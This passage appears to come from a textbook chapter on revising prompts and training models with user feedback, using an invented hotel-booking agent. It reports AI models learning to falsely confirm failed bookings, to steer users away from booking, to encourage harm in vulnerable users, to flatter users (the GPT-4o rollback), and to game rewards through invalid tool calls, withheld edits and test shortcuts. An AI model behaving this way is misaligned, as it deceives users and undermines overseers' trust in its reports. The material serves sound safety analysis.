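But 60 earlier successes are a small safety check. If a new prompt broke 2% of the bookings that used to work, a random test of 60 would include none of the broken ones about 30% of the time (0.98 to the power of 60). Among the agent's 8,000 successes, 2% would be 160 new failures. A larger test set makes missing the problem less likely, and a live test on real customers can follow before full release.

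### Telling an improvement from chance

When the developer reran version 23 without changing anything, it correctly handled two of the cases users had complained about. Language models often give different answers to the same input, so cases chosen because they failed will sometimes succeed on a second try. The developer should therefore compare a new prompt with a fresh run of the old one, not with the original failures.

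Jiang and colleagues reworded an instruction in their diagnostic system without changing its meaning. This changed 9 of 171 diagnoses in one run and 11 in another, and only two cases changed in both. They used this variation as a baseline for judging the twelve changes they tried, and accepted three.

They also tested a fix to the assistant's own prompt, because the assistant often asked follow-up questions when it already had enough information. On 288 questions and with two different models, the new prompt reduced the needless questions, but the assistant also failed more often to ask for details it did need, the opposite of the mistake in version 24. Improvements outnumbered new errors by about four to one, and the researchers left it to experts to decide whether that was good enough. Answers that the edit wasn't meant to affect also changed. The team says it would need a placebo edit,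 without the new instruction, to separate the instruction's effect from that of editing the prompt at all.

Developers can store the test cases and run them after every edit. *Self-Regression-Test* (2026) does this for agents that rewrite their own skills, which are stored procedures for recurring tasks. Its tests check that a result meets certain conditions, rather than requiring the same output as before. After updates, agents using these tests passed 90.3% of hidden checks of reworded requests and old tasks, compared with 71.0% for agents whose tests required identical output. In a separate trial with 300 harmful and 300 harmless edits, the tests missed 11% of the harmful ones and wrongly reversed 8% of the harmless ones.

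Stored tests can also preserve old mistakes. When the researchers recorded faulty outputs from 60 skills as correct, the tests blocked 31% of the edits that would have fixed them. Letting the system retire outdated conditions lowered this to 8%. The booking developer would have the same problem if they chose "earlier successes" by thumbs up instead of by the hotel's records. BK-05230 would then become a test that requires the agent to book one night.

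### Do comments lead to better answers?

Researchers disagree about whether a model revises its answers better when it is given users' comments. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found mixed results in two public collections of chat logs. For questions where the user had complained about the old answer, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote one new answer using the question, the old answer and the complaint, and another using only the question. A reward model then chose between them. The answer written with the complaint won 48% of the comparisons when the reward model was also given the complaint, and only 19% when it wasn't.

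The researchers also trained small models on the new answers. With data from one of the collections, WildChat, these were the average scores:

| Trained model and test | Answers written without the complaint | Answers written with it |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, short questions (MT-Bench) | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| Mistral-7B, short questions (MT-Bench) | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| Vicuna-7B, long real requests (WildBench) | 27.97 | 23.38 |
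| Mistral-7B, long real requests (WildBench) | 51.66 | 31.80 |

They suggest that the longer requests state clearly what the user wants, and that training a model to guess unspoken wishes makes it follow such requests less closely. The complaints were also noisy. In conversations the researchers had labelled by hand, the model that searched for feedback found only 36% of it, and 39% of what it flagged wasn't feedback.

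Don-Yehiya and colleagues think the comments were more useful than such results suggest and that the evaluation was at fault. They checked whether a revision fixed the specific problem the user had raised. They had the model revise the old answer twice, once with the user's comment and once without it. The large model was Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the small one was Qwen3-8B. They tested the models on real conversations and on correct answers in which they had planted faults. In one, they removed the condition from a database command, so that it deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones.

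| Share of faults fixed | Without the comment | With the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults, large model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted faults, small model | 49.2% | 80.8% |
| Real conversations, large model | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, small model | 26% | 53% |

These comments on planted faults explained how to fix the problem. Vaguer comments helped less. Naming the problem without the solution raised the share by about 6 points for the large model and 17 for the small one, and commenting only "wrong" raised it by about 3 and 10 points, respectively.

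The team then asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answer was better, without showing it the comment. On the real conversations, it preferred the large model's revision made without the comment 55% of the time and the one made with it 32% of the time. Even when only the revision made with the comment had fixed the fault, the judge chose it 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. Further tests suggested that models have trouble recognising the faults they can't fix alone. Revisions made without comments also changed style more often, and the judge seemed to favour those changes.

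The results on planted faults are convincing because the researchers knew what was wrong, but the results on real conversations are weaker. An AI judge decided whether each revision addressed the user's comment, which favours revisions whose writer had read the comment. If the user was mistaken, a revision that followed the comment would still count as a fix. When people checked a sample of the judge's decisions, their agreement with it (kappa) was 0.81 for the planted faults but only 0.24 for the real conversations.

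The two studies also made different comparisons. In the earlier one, only the version informed by the complaint was based on the weak old answer, which may have limited its quality. Neither study tested changes to a system prompt, but both show that results depend heavily on the measure. An AI judge that compares confirmations from versions 23 and 25 might prefer the more polished message and overlook the missing night, so the developer should count correct reservations instead.

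### Automatic prompt optimisers

Software can also write and test the revisions. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) present a method that works like this:

1. Start with a simple prompt. Divide the example tasks into one set for feedback and one for selection, and score the prompt on the selection set.
2. Choose a prompt from the pool of candidates. Only prompts that have the best score on at least one selection task are eligible, and those that lead on more tasks are more likely to be chosen.
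3. Run the chosen prompt on a few feedback tasks, and collect the traces, scores and written feedback.
4. Have a language model work out from these what went wrong and rewrite the prompt.
5. Run the new prompt on the same few tasks. Discard it if the average score hasn't improved.
6. Otherwise, score it on the whole selection set and add it to the pool.
7. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the best average on the selection set.

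Step 2 keeps prompts with unusual strengths so that later revisions can build on them. For example, the prompt that handles group bookings best stays in the pool even if another has a better average. On four tasks, choosing prompts this way raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best prompt so far.

The written feedback can be an error message from a program or a person's explanation of a score. For the booking agent, it could be "asked for two nights, got one", and the score could come from the hotel's record. The experiments used feedback from automatic checks, so they only indirectly support using comments from a product's users.

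| Average score on six tasks | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| MIPROv2, an earlier optimiser | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 48.9 | Not tested |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |
| GEPA, also merging prompts | 52.4 | 66.4 |

GEPA needed about 3,900 attempts per task on average, while reinforcement learning used 24,000. But reinforcement learning did better on one set of maths problems, and the GEPA variant that merges prompts lowered Qwen's score on an instruction-following test from 36.9 to 28.2.

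Later results depended on the task. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) tried GEPA on two newer models. It raised accuracy on maths problems from 85.2% to 90.8% for one and from 82.8% to 90.4% for the other. On HotpotQA, where answers combine facts from several documents, it improved neither model, perhaps because both already did well with a one-line prompt.

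Optimisers can also pick a prompt that was merely lucky. The researchers tested a second one, SkillOpt, which edits a document of instructions. On HotpotQA, it raised one model's score on the selection tasks from 0.620 to 0.776, but the score on new tasks fell by 3.2 points. They give a rough formula for how much better the best of k useless revisions will look after testing on n tasks:

Apparent gain ≈ (σ ÷ √n) × √(2 ln k)

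Here σ is the standard deviation, across tasks, of the difference between the new and old scores. Suppose the booking developer tries ten revisions on 100 sessions and σ is 0.3. The best revision could look about 6 points better (0.03 × 2.15) even if none of them helps. In the researchers' simulations, the typical gain from luck was somewhat smaller. A final test on sessions not used in the search guards against mistaking luck for improvement.

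Prompts written this way can also become long. *ESPO* (2026), which presents a newer optimiser, reports that GEPA's prompts accumulate redundant rules. On a task with tweets, GEPA's prompt was longer than ESPO's (1,279 characters against 774) but scored 6.2 points lower. Across seven datasets, ESPO averaged 74.7% and GEPA 70.9%.

Irrelevant text in a prompt can make a model much less accurate. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to search for additions that would make a model fail. Trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, inserted around an instruction on how to format answers, cut GPT-5 Mini's score on competition maths from 76% to 10%. This was a search for the worst case, but the result is still a good reason to delete instructions that no longer help.

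User comments can also introduce one customer's preferences into a prompt used for everyone. According to *Lineage Is Memory* (2026), one version of GEPA instructs the model that rewrites the prompt to include domain-specific facts from the feedback, and by default each revision draws on only three examples. A customer's favourite hotel could therefore end up in the prompt. Developers should filter out personal wishes and private details before the comments reach the optimiser.

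### Reviewing a proposed instruction

Some systems check the evidence for a proposed instruction before adopting it. *PFAgent* (2026) describes an assistant for analysing electricity grids whose users can flag an error and mark its cause. Sentences of guidance based on verified failures are then added to the system prompt.

In *ESI*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a separate reviewer to check proposed changes to the guidance given to a language model that directs robot arms. The reviewer checks whether records of the robot's work support the supposed cause, whether the agent could recognise the situation when it arises, and whether the change would preserve what already works. The same checks apply when the evidence comes from user comments.

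In one case, a robot had trouble turning a keyboard because its fingers slid over the edge. The proposed guidance was to change its height if it missed the edge, and its point of contact if the keyboard moved the wrong way. The reviewer found that the robot had already tried both kinds of adjustment, so there was no evidence that a missing instruction was the cause, and the proposal stayed unpublished. The developer of a booking agent can likewise check whether the prompt already covers a complaint. If the prompt required the agent to confirm the length of stay and the agent ignored it, repeating the instruction is unlikely to fix the problem.

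When the team replaced the adapted guidance with the basic version, the robot's success rate on 100 test cases fell from 52% to 41%. The adapted guidance also included reference images, and the team didn't test the agent without the reviewer, so the difference doesn't show how much the review contributed. The reviewer reads old records but never runs the new prompt, so it could have found good evidence for version 24 of the booking prompt without discovering that customers would leave when the agent asked for dates they had already given.

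## Training a model's policy on user feedback

In 22 of the 200 failed bookings that received a thumbs down, the agent had the right instructions and information but still chose the wrong room. The error was the model's, so a new prompt is unlikely to help. The developer can switch to a better model or train the current one. Training can change behaviour more widely than a prompt edit, including in situations no customer complained about, and nobody can read the change before release. Twenty-two complaints are also too few to train on, so the developer would need to use every available rating, including the mistaken ones.

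### Pairs and single labels

Most training on human judgments uses comparisons. An annotator reads two replies to the same message and picks the better one. A reward model then learns to give each reply a score, so that:

Chance that people prefer A to B = σ(score of A − score of B)

Here σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two replies have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises a reply's chance to 73%. The developer then trains the policy to write replies that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, leaves out the reward model and trains the policy directly on the pairs.

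Ratings from a product rarely come in pairs. One customer asks for a room in Lisbon and gives the confirmation a thumbs up, and another gives a thumbs down to a booking in Oslo. Neither rating compares two replies to the same request. There are several ways to train on such data anyway:

| Method | Effect of a thumbs up | Effect of a thumbs down |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | The policy imitates the reply | The developer discards the reply |
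| Reweighting | The policy imitates the reply more strongly | The policy imitates the reply more weakly |
| Reward model | A second model learns to score such replies higher | A second model learns to score such replies lower |
| KTO | The policy becomes more likely to write the reply | The policy becomes less likely to write the reply |

Filtering and reweighting only train the policy to imitate existing replies, so it can't learn from a thumbs down what to avoid. A reward model can score replies that no customer has seen, but the policy can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

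Han and colleagues tested how much accuracy a reward model loses when it learns from labels on single replies instead of comparisons. They took Anthropic's public dataset of paired replies, randomly removed one reply from each pair, and labelled the other good or bad. The reward model trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate at picking preferred replies than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap shrank with more data. However, these labels were cleaner than thumbs ratings because they came from people who had compared two replies.

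### The KTO loss

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, presented a training method that needs only a good or bad label for each reply. The letters stand for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Their prospect theory describes how people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. In KTO, each rated reply has a loss, and training lowers the average:

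Loss after a thumbs up = λ_D − λ_D × σ(β × (r − z))

Loss after a thumbs down = λ_U − λ_U × σ(β × (z − r))

The symbols mean the following:

- r is the natural logarithm of π_θ(y|x) ÷ π_ref(y|x). Here x is the conversation so far and y is the reply. π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training writes that reply, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model does. At the start the two models are identical, so r is 0.
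- z is the reference point, which measures how far the model has moved from its starting point overall. Formally, it is the average of r over replies the model itself would write, a quantity known as the KL divergence.
- β controls how soon the loss levels off as r moves away from z. A common setting is 0.1.
- λ_D and λ_U are the weights for desirable and undesirable replies, both 1 by default.

Suppose a customer gave a thumbs up to a confirmation that repeats both dates. Partway through training, the model is 20 times as likely to write this confirmation as it was at the start, so r = ln 20 = 3.0. If z is 1, then σ(0.1 × (3 − 1)) = σ(0.2) = 0.55, and the loss is 1 − 0.55 = 0.45, down from 0.50 at the start. If the customer had given a thumbs down, the loss would now be 0.55, and training would lower the probability of this confirmation.

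The reference point z discourages the model from making a reply more likely regardless of the request. Estimating z exactly would mean generating many replies, so Ethayarajh and colleagues match each request in a small batch with the reply to a different request. They average r over these mismatched pairs and use 0 if the average is negative. If the model becomes more likely to write "Your room is booked" whatever the customer asked, r rises for the mismatched pairs too, so z rises and the loss hardly falls. To lower the loss substantially, the model has to learn what made the reply right for that particular request.

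The weights λ_D and λ_U can compensate for unequal numbers of desirable and undesirable replies. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that the total weight of the desirable replies (λ_D times their number) is between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the undesirable ones (λ_U times their number). The booking agent has 180 thumbs up and 240 thumbs down, so if λ_U is 1, λ_D should be between 1.33 and 2. Ethayarajh and colleagues add that a developer may want to give the undesirable replies more total weight when avoiding harm matters most, which could apply to an agent that spends customers' money.

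In tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO, although it learned from less informative labels. Most of these labels came from splitting up comparisons, so the researchers also trained a model with KTO on only one reply per request. An AI judge preferred this model's answers to reference answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO, which had more data. Each figure had a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so the two methods were roughly level. None of the labels were thumbs ratings from customers who couldn't see the work.

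### Wrong labels

KTO gives less weight to labels that conflict with what the model has learned. The slope of the loss determines how strongly an example changes the model. With the settings above, the slope is 0.025 when r equals z and 0.00025, a hundredth of that, when r is 60 below z. If a customer accidentally clicked thumbs up on a garbled message that the model has become very unlikely to write, the rating has almost no effect. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that KTO can also ignore correct examples that are hard to learn. For such cases, they suggest a smaller β and more passes through the data.

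This protects against scattered mistakes but not against mistakes that many customers share. The version of the booking agent that hides its errors received 144 thumbs up for failed bookings. These ratings all reward the same kind of message, a normal-looking confirmation, so training on them with KTO would make false confirmations more likely.

When users disagree about the same reply, KTO with equal weights favours the majority. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that this would be wrong under many theories of fairness. If most customers dislike being asked about wheelchair access, training could stop the agent from asking even the few who need it.

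### The Qwen Team's comparison

*The Verification Horizon* compares three ways of training on the same conversations between senior engineers and a coding assistant. An AI judge had labelled the engineers' reactions positive, negative or neutral. Plain fine-tuning did not use these labels and trained the model to imitate all of the assistant's work equally. Reweighting weighted the work by the engineer's reaction to it: 1.2 for positive, 1.0 for neutral and 0.8 for negative. The third method was a version of KTO.

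The weight for negative reactions made a large difference. The scores are averages over three versions of SWE-bench, the collection of software repair tasks:

| Weight of work that drew a negative reaction | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 0 (discarded) | 37.2% |
| 0.5 | 35.1% |
| 0.8 | 44.4% |
| 1 (plain fine-tuning) | 41.8% |

Discarding the criticised work lowered the score by 4.6 points, while slightly reducing its weight raised it by 2.6. Discarding whole conversations that had ended in failure or with the user giving up didn't improve the score significantly either. The Qwen Team explain that criticised work still contains useful material. If a booking agent finds the right hotels, compares prices correctly and then reserves the wrong room, a filter that deletes the session also deletes the good steps. But a weight of 0.5 did worse than 0, which doesn't fit this explanation, so the exact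 scores may partly reflect chance.

The result doesn't contradict Kongsilp's collapsed runs, in which small agents imitated a few failures that had been mistaken for successes. The Qwen Team's model had far more data, and most of it was not criticised.

The team's version of KTO, Span-KTO, applies the loss to parts of a conversation. A span is the assistant's complete response to one request, including the steps it took. Each span gets its own r, calculated as in ordinary KTO, but the method differs in two other ways:

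1. z is a running average of r over recent spans, instead of an estimate from mismatched pairs.
2. Spans with a neutral reaction don't enter the preference loss. The model imitates them as in plain fine-tuning.

About three quarters of the engineers' reactions were neutral, so a method that used only clear verdicts would have discarded most of the data.

The model trained with Span-KTO solved 59.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for plain fine-tuning and about 55% for reweighting. On the company's own software tasks, its success rate was 28.1%, compared with 14.8% for plain fine-tuning. On OctoBench, which tests whether an agent follows the instructions built into its working environment, plain fine-tuning scored 62.3%, reweighting 67.0% and Span-KTO 67.4%, so reweighting, the simpler method, achieved nearly all of the gain.

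Span-KTO's advantage over reweighting depends on the settings. Span-KTO averaged 47.8% on the three versions of SWE-bench with β at 0.01, but 43.8% with β at 0.02, slightly below the best result for reweighting. The team chose the best setting using the same benchmarks on which they reported the results, which tends to overstate that setting's performance. Giving negative spans their full weight worked better than reducing it, presumably because Span-KTO moves the model away from the criticised work instead of making the model imitate it less.

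### What a coding benchmark shows about users

SWE-bench runs software tests on the agent's changes, without users. The gains are therefore good evidence that the engineers' reactions contained information about how to write correct code, but weaker evidence that people would find the agent better to work with. The team also used an AI judge to score the agent's behaviour on SWE-bench Verified. On tasks the agents failed to solve, Span-KTO scored 34.5% higher than plain fine-tuning for efficiency and 26.5% higher for communication. That suggests fewer pointless retries and clearer reports of problems, which users would probably appreciate, though a live trial would be needed to confirm it.

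An agent can pass the tests without doing the work properly. In a separate experiment, the Qwen Team trained a model by reinforcement learning on test results alone. In 41% of its attempts on SWE-bench Verified, that model passed the tests but used a suspicious shortcut, such as looking up the original fix. The comparison of plain fine-tuning, reweighting and Span-KTO counted solved tasks without correcting for such shortcuts.

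The engineers could also run the code to see whether it worked. A hotel guest reading a confirmation has no comparable way to check it, so a model trained by the same method on the guest's reactions could learn much worse habits.

### Training on hearts at Meta

Han and colleagues trained a chatbot on the reactions of ordinary users. They built a reward model to predict whether a reply from the Meta AI chatbot would get a heart reaction. They trained the reward model on a million examples and made sure that 10% of them had hearts, because hearts are rare in normal use.

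One reason for choosing hearts was that people who gave them tended to keep using the product. Among new users, a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs up. These are correlations, and people who like a chatbot may be more likely both to react and to return.

The reward model distinguished replies with hearts from those without fairly well, scoring 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. But it was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals because users seldom give refusals a heart. Removing examples that rewarded unsafe replies barely reduced this bias, so the team relied on a separate safety score during training.

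They trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three used the same weights for helpfulness and safety, 0.7 and 0.3, and differed only in the weight for predicted hearts. Each version then answered at least a million messages from randomly assigned users:

| Weight for predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from real users | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
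| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

The heart-trained models were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. The number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship advice and companionship. The version with the highest weight also said goodbye for no reason. When a user typed gibberish, it could answer every message with another farewell.

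The 28% rise was small in absolute terms, from about 100 to 128 hearts per 100,000 messages. The increase for the middle version was barely statistically significant, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 18.7%. The calculation treats every message as independent, although the same person can send many, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. The helpfulness score fell by 16% in the most strongly trained version. That score also came from a model, but one trained on annotators' comparisons of how useful replies were.

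The experiment shows that training on reactions can produce more of those reactions from real people, but not that it serves those people better. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply already scores well for helpfulness. The method they used adds up the scores instead, so enough charm can make up for a less useful answer. Nie and colleagues, also at Meta, later chose to use a model of thumbs ratings only to rank candidate replies.

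### Cursor's live training

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains on users' reactions within hours. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how they first did this with Tab, which suggests the programmer's next edit. Users accept a suggestion by pressing a key. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for making a suggestion is:

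0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance that the user accepts it is above 25%. After training, it made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. That works out to about the same number of accepted suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), with fewer unwanted ones interrupting the programmer.

Unlike thumbs ratings, the reward covers cases where the agent stays silent. An agent that learns from ratings alone gets no credit for staying silent when it doesn't know what to do.

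*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar system for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. The team collects users' reactions to the current version, converts them into rewards, updates the model and runs a set of tests. If the tests show no serious decline, the team releases the new version. One cycle takes about five hours. This speed keeps the data relevant, because reactions to an old version are less useful for improving a model that has since changed.

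In a comparison that assigned users at random, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Cursor gives no margins of error. An edit that remains is a better sign of success than an immediate thumbs up, because the programmer has to keep working with the code. But flawed code can also remain if nobody has noticed the flaw.

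The model learned two ways to exploit the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make an invalid call on tasks it would probably fail, which avoided a bad score. The team fixed this by counting such calls as failures. The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until the team noticed and changed the reward.

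Training on hearts had the opposite effect at Meta, whose chatbots asked about half as many follow-up questions as before. Neither company set out to change how often its model asked questions. Developers should therefore track behaviour like this as well as the score during training.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder with live users than in a simulation, because real people trying to get work done will object. That is plausible when users can see what went wrong. A programmer notices when the agent keeps asking questions and never edits the file, but a hotel customer doesn't notice a missing reservation until later. By then, a system with a five-hour cycle may have trained on the customer's thumbs up many times.

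### Four settings with simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., November 2024) showed how badly this kind of training can go wrong. The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on feedback from simulated users. In each round, another language model played the users and rated Llama's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, updated the model with KTO, and started the next round with the new version.

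They used about 128,000 different opening situations in four settings:

| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Felt drawn to something harmful, such as gambling or theft, and welcomed encouragement | To encourage it |
| Booking | Wanted a flight, hotel, restaurant or event ticket, but the booking tool failed | To claim success, discourage the booking or ignore the error |
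| Advice | Was unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
| Politics | Revealed a political opinion in a question | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model had gone through safety training and behaved well except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and got worse as training continued. The same thing happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

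The booking setting closely resembles the version of the invented agent that hides its errors. The simulated customers couldn't see the tool's error message, and they tended to give low ratings when the model mentioned it. The model learned to say the booking had gone through. In some conversations it instead tried to talk the customer out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

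Behaviour learned in one setting sometimes appeared in another. The model trained only to give advice also consistently gave deceptive answers about bookings, although it had never been trained to make them. A developer who trains an agent on ratings for one task should therefore test it on its other tasks.

### Targeting a few vulnerable users

Not every user in the therapy setting would want encouragement to gamble, so Williams and colleagues made most of the simulated users give sensible ratings and only a minority reward harmful encouragement. The model received notes about each user, which described the vulnerable ones as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

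Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. This earned the highest ratings from both groups. A developer who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance (0.98^100) of seeing no vulnerable users.

The model could learn to tell vulnerable users from others even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. Follow-up tests used equal numbers of both kinds of user. In one version, the only difference was a favourite colour, red for vulnerable users and blue for the rest, and the model learned to use it. In another version, the opening messages were identical, so the model could learn about the user only from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others.

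Standard safety tests missed most of this. Scores on two tests for sycophancy and one for toxic language often hardly changed after training. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores were no different from the original model's. Such tests don't contain the cues that trigger the behaviour, so the developer has to test on conversations like those in the training data.

Asking the model to write out its reasoning before answering didn't reliably reveal the problem either, because the reasoning usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

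### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harm. The first was to mix in examples from two public safety datasets. Even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. They did improve the model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer relying on those tests could have concluded that the problem was under control.

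The second was an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, which removed harmful conversations before each round of training. The researchers tried four versions:

- a general instruction to identify harmful behaviour
- a written set of principles to judge by
- a five-point harm score, with removal of anything above 2
- the general instruction again, but with the removed conversations used as negative examples

The filters often reduced harm, but no single filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, they stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it then learned to steer customers away from booking, which is harder to recognise as deception. This happened even though the researchers gave the judge the tool calls and error messages that customers couldn't see, and listed hiding an error as an example of deception in its instructions.

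The filters failed in the booking and advice settings because the judge missed subtle steering. As a result, many of the conversations it let through were harmful. In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, and those that remained were much milder, but the model still learned harmful behavior from these borderline cases. If the most encouraging of the permitted replies still get the best ratings, each round of training can make the model a little more encouraging.

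A stronger judge would probably catch more failures, as in the tests by Andrade and colleagues, but those tests used agents that hadn't trained against the judge. When a judge selects the training conversations, the model learns from the failures the judge misses, so the judge's accuracy can fall over successive rounds.

### Does it matter that the users were simulated?

The most obvious objection is that a language model will enjoy flattery if told to. Williams and colleagues concede that parts of their design were unrealistic. The booking tool always failed, and in the advice setting, users who did something harmful had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. The researchers wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, and we can't estimate from their experiment how often it would in a real product.

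The objection is weaker for the booking setting than for the other three. The customers there didn't need to be gullible, since real customers can't see a tool's error message either. The tool always failed, but this matters less than it seems, because the agent can see whether a reservation has gone through and can learn separate habits for successes and failures. In the invented example, customers gave a thumbs up to 9.1% of the failures they rated when the agent reported errors and 75% when it hid them. Rarer failures would slow learning, but hiding them would still earn better ratings.

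Later evidence from real people supports the general mechanism. Trained on feedback from live users, Meta's chatbots learned to say goodbye and Cursor's agent learned to avoid penalties. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o. In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, a chatbot learned habits from simulated customers' immediate feedback that also misled human shoppers.

There is no comparable evidence that a deployed model has learned to single out vulnerable users. Williams and colleagues note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This doesn't show that the training caused the harm, and an experiment to test this would be unethical. Until someone finds a safe way to study the question, developers have good reason not to give notes about users' personalities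 to any model that trains on those users' ratings. Some risk would remain, because the conversation itself can reveal who is easily led.

### Separate labels for the booking and the report

The booking agent's developer can replace each rating with the hotel's record before training, which would correct the 60 mistaken labels among the original 420. But this alone wouldn't teach the agent to be honest. If every failed booking counts as bad, an agent that admits the failure gets the same label as one that claims success, so training doesn't favor the honest reply.

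The developer can avoid this by dividing the session into spans. The search and the reservation get one label, based on whether the hotel has the right booking. The closing message gets another, based on whether it matches the hotel's record. In a failed session with an honest message, the search and reservation are labeled bad and the message is labeled good. The developer can still use customers' ratings for qualities that can't be checked against the record, such as tone and length, preferably to choose among messages that have already passed the accuracy check.

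## Deciding whether a changed agent can be released

Training an agent on thumbs ratings will usually improve its thumbs ratings, just as the chatbots that Meta trained on hearts received more hearts. The increase shows that the training worked, but not that customers are better off, so it should count for little in the release decision. A developer should judge a change by signals that weren't used to make it. For example, if customers' comments led to a new prompt, the developer should use the hotel's records to decide whether to keep it. OpenAI and Meta have both described updates that scored well on measures close to what they were trained on but turned out worse.

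### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week at the time.

OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The weight of each signal shapes how the model behaves. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresher data and memory, which is what ChatGPT retains about a user. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

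The combined model then went through OpenAI's usual review. It did well on stored test questions, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. Experienced staff also talked to the model, and some said it felt slightly off. But they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, as some were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk for a while.

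OpenAI released the model because users in the A/B test had responded well, even though a few people had unfavorable impressions of it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was poorly suited to settle the question because it measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the training had just rewarded the model for earning thumbs up. Including more users would have made the result more precise, but wouldn't have shown whether users liked the model for good reasons.

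The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### How sure OpenAI was about the cause

OpenAI's first explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said plainly that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The longer account of 2 May was more careful about the cause:

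| Claim | How sure OpenAI was |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward based on thumbs ratings | Stated as fact |
| No release test tracked sycophancy | Stated as fact |
| The changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check | "We believe" |
| Users' feedback amplified the shift | "Likely" |
| Each of the changes contributed | "May have", in an early assessment |
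| Memory made the sycophancy worse | Seen in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

OpenAI does not say in either account that it retrained the model without the thumbs reward, which would have shown how much that signal mattered. The episode is therefore strong evidence that a normal release process can miss sycophancy, but weaker evidence that thumbs ratings caused it.

OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception and unreliability block a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative and A/B test results looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try updates early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. In its first account, it had said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback.

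### What OpenAI has reported since

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It didn't say in that statement whether it still used thumbs ratings as a reward.

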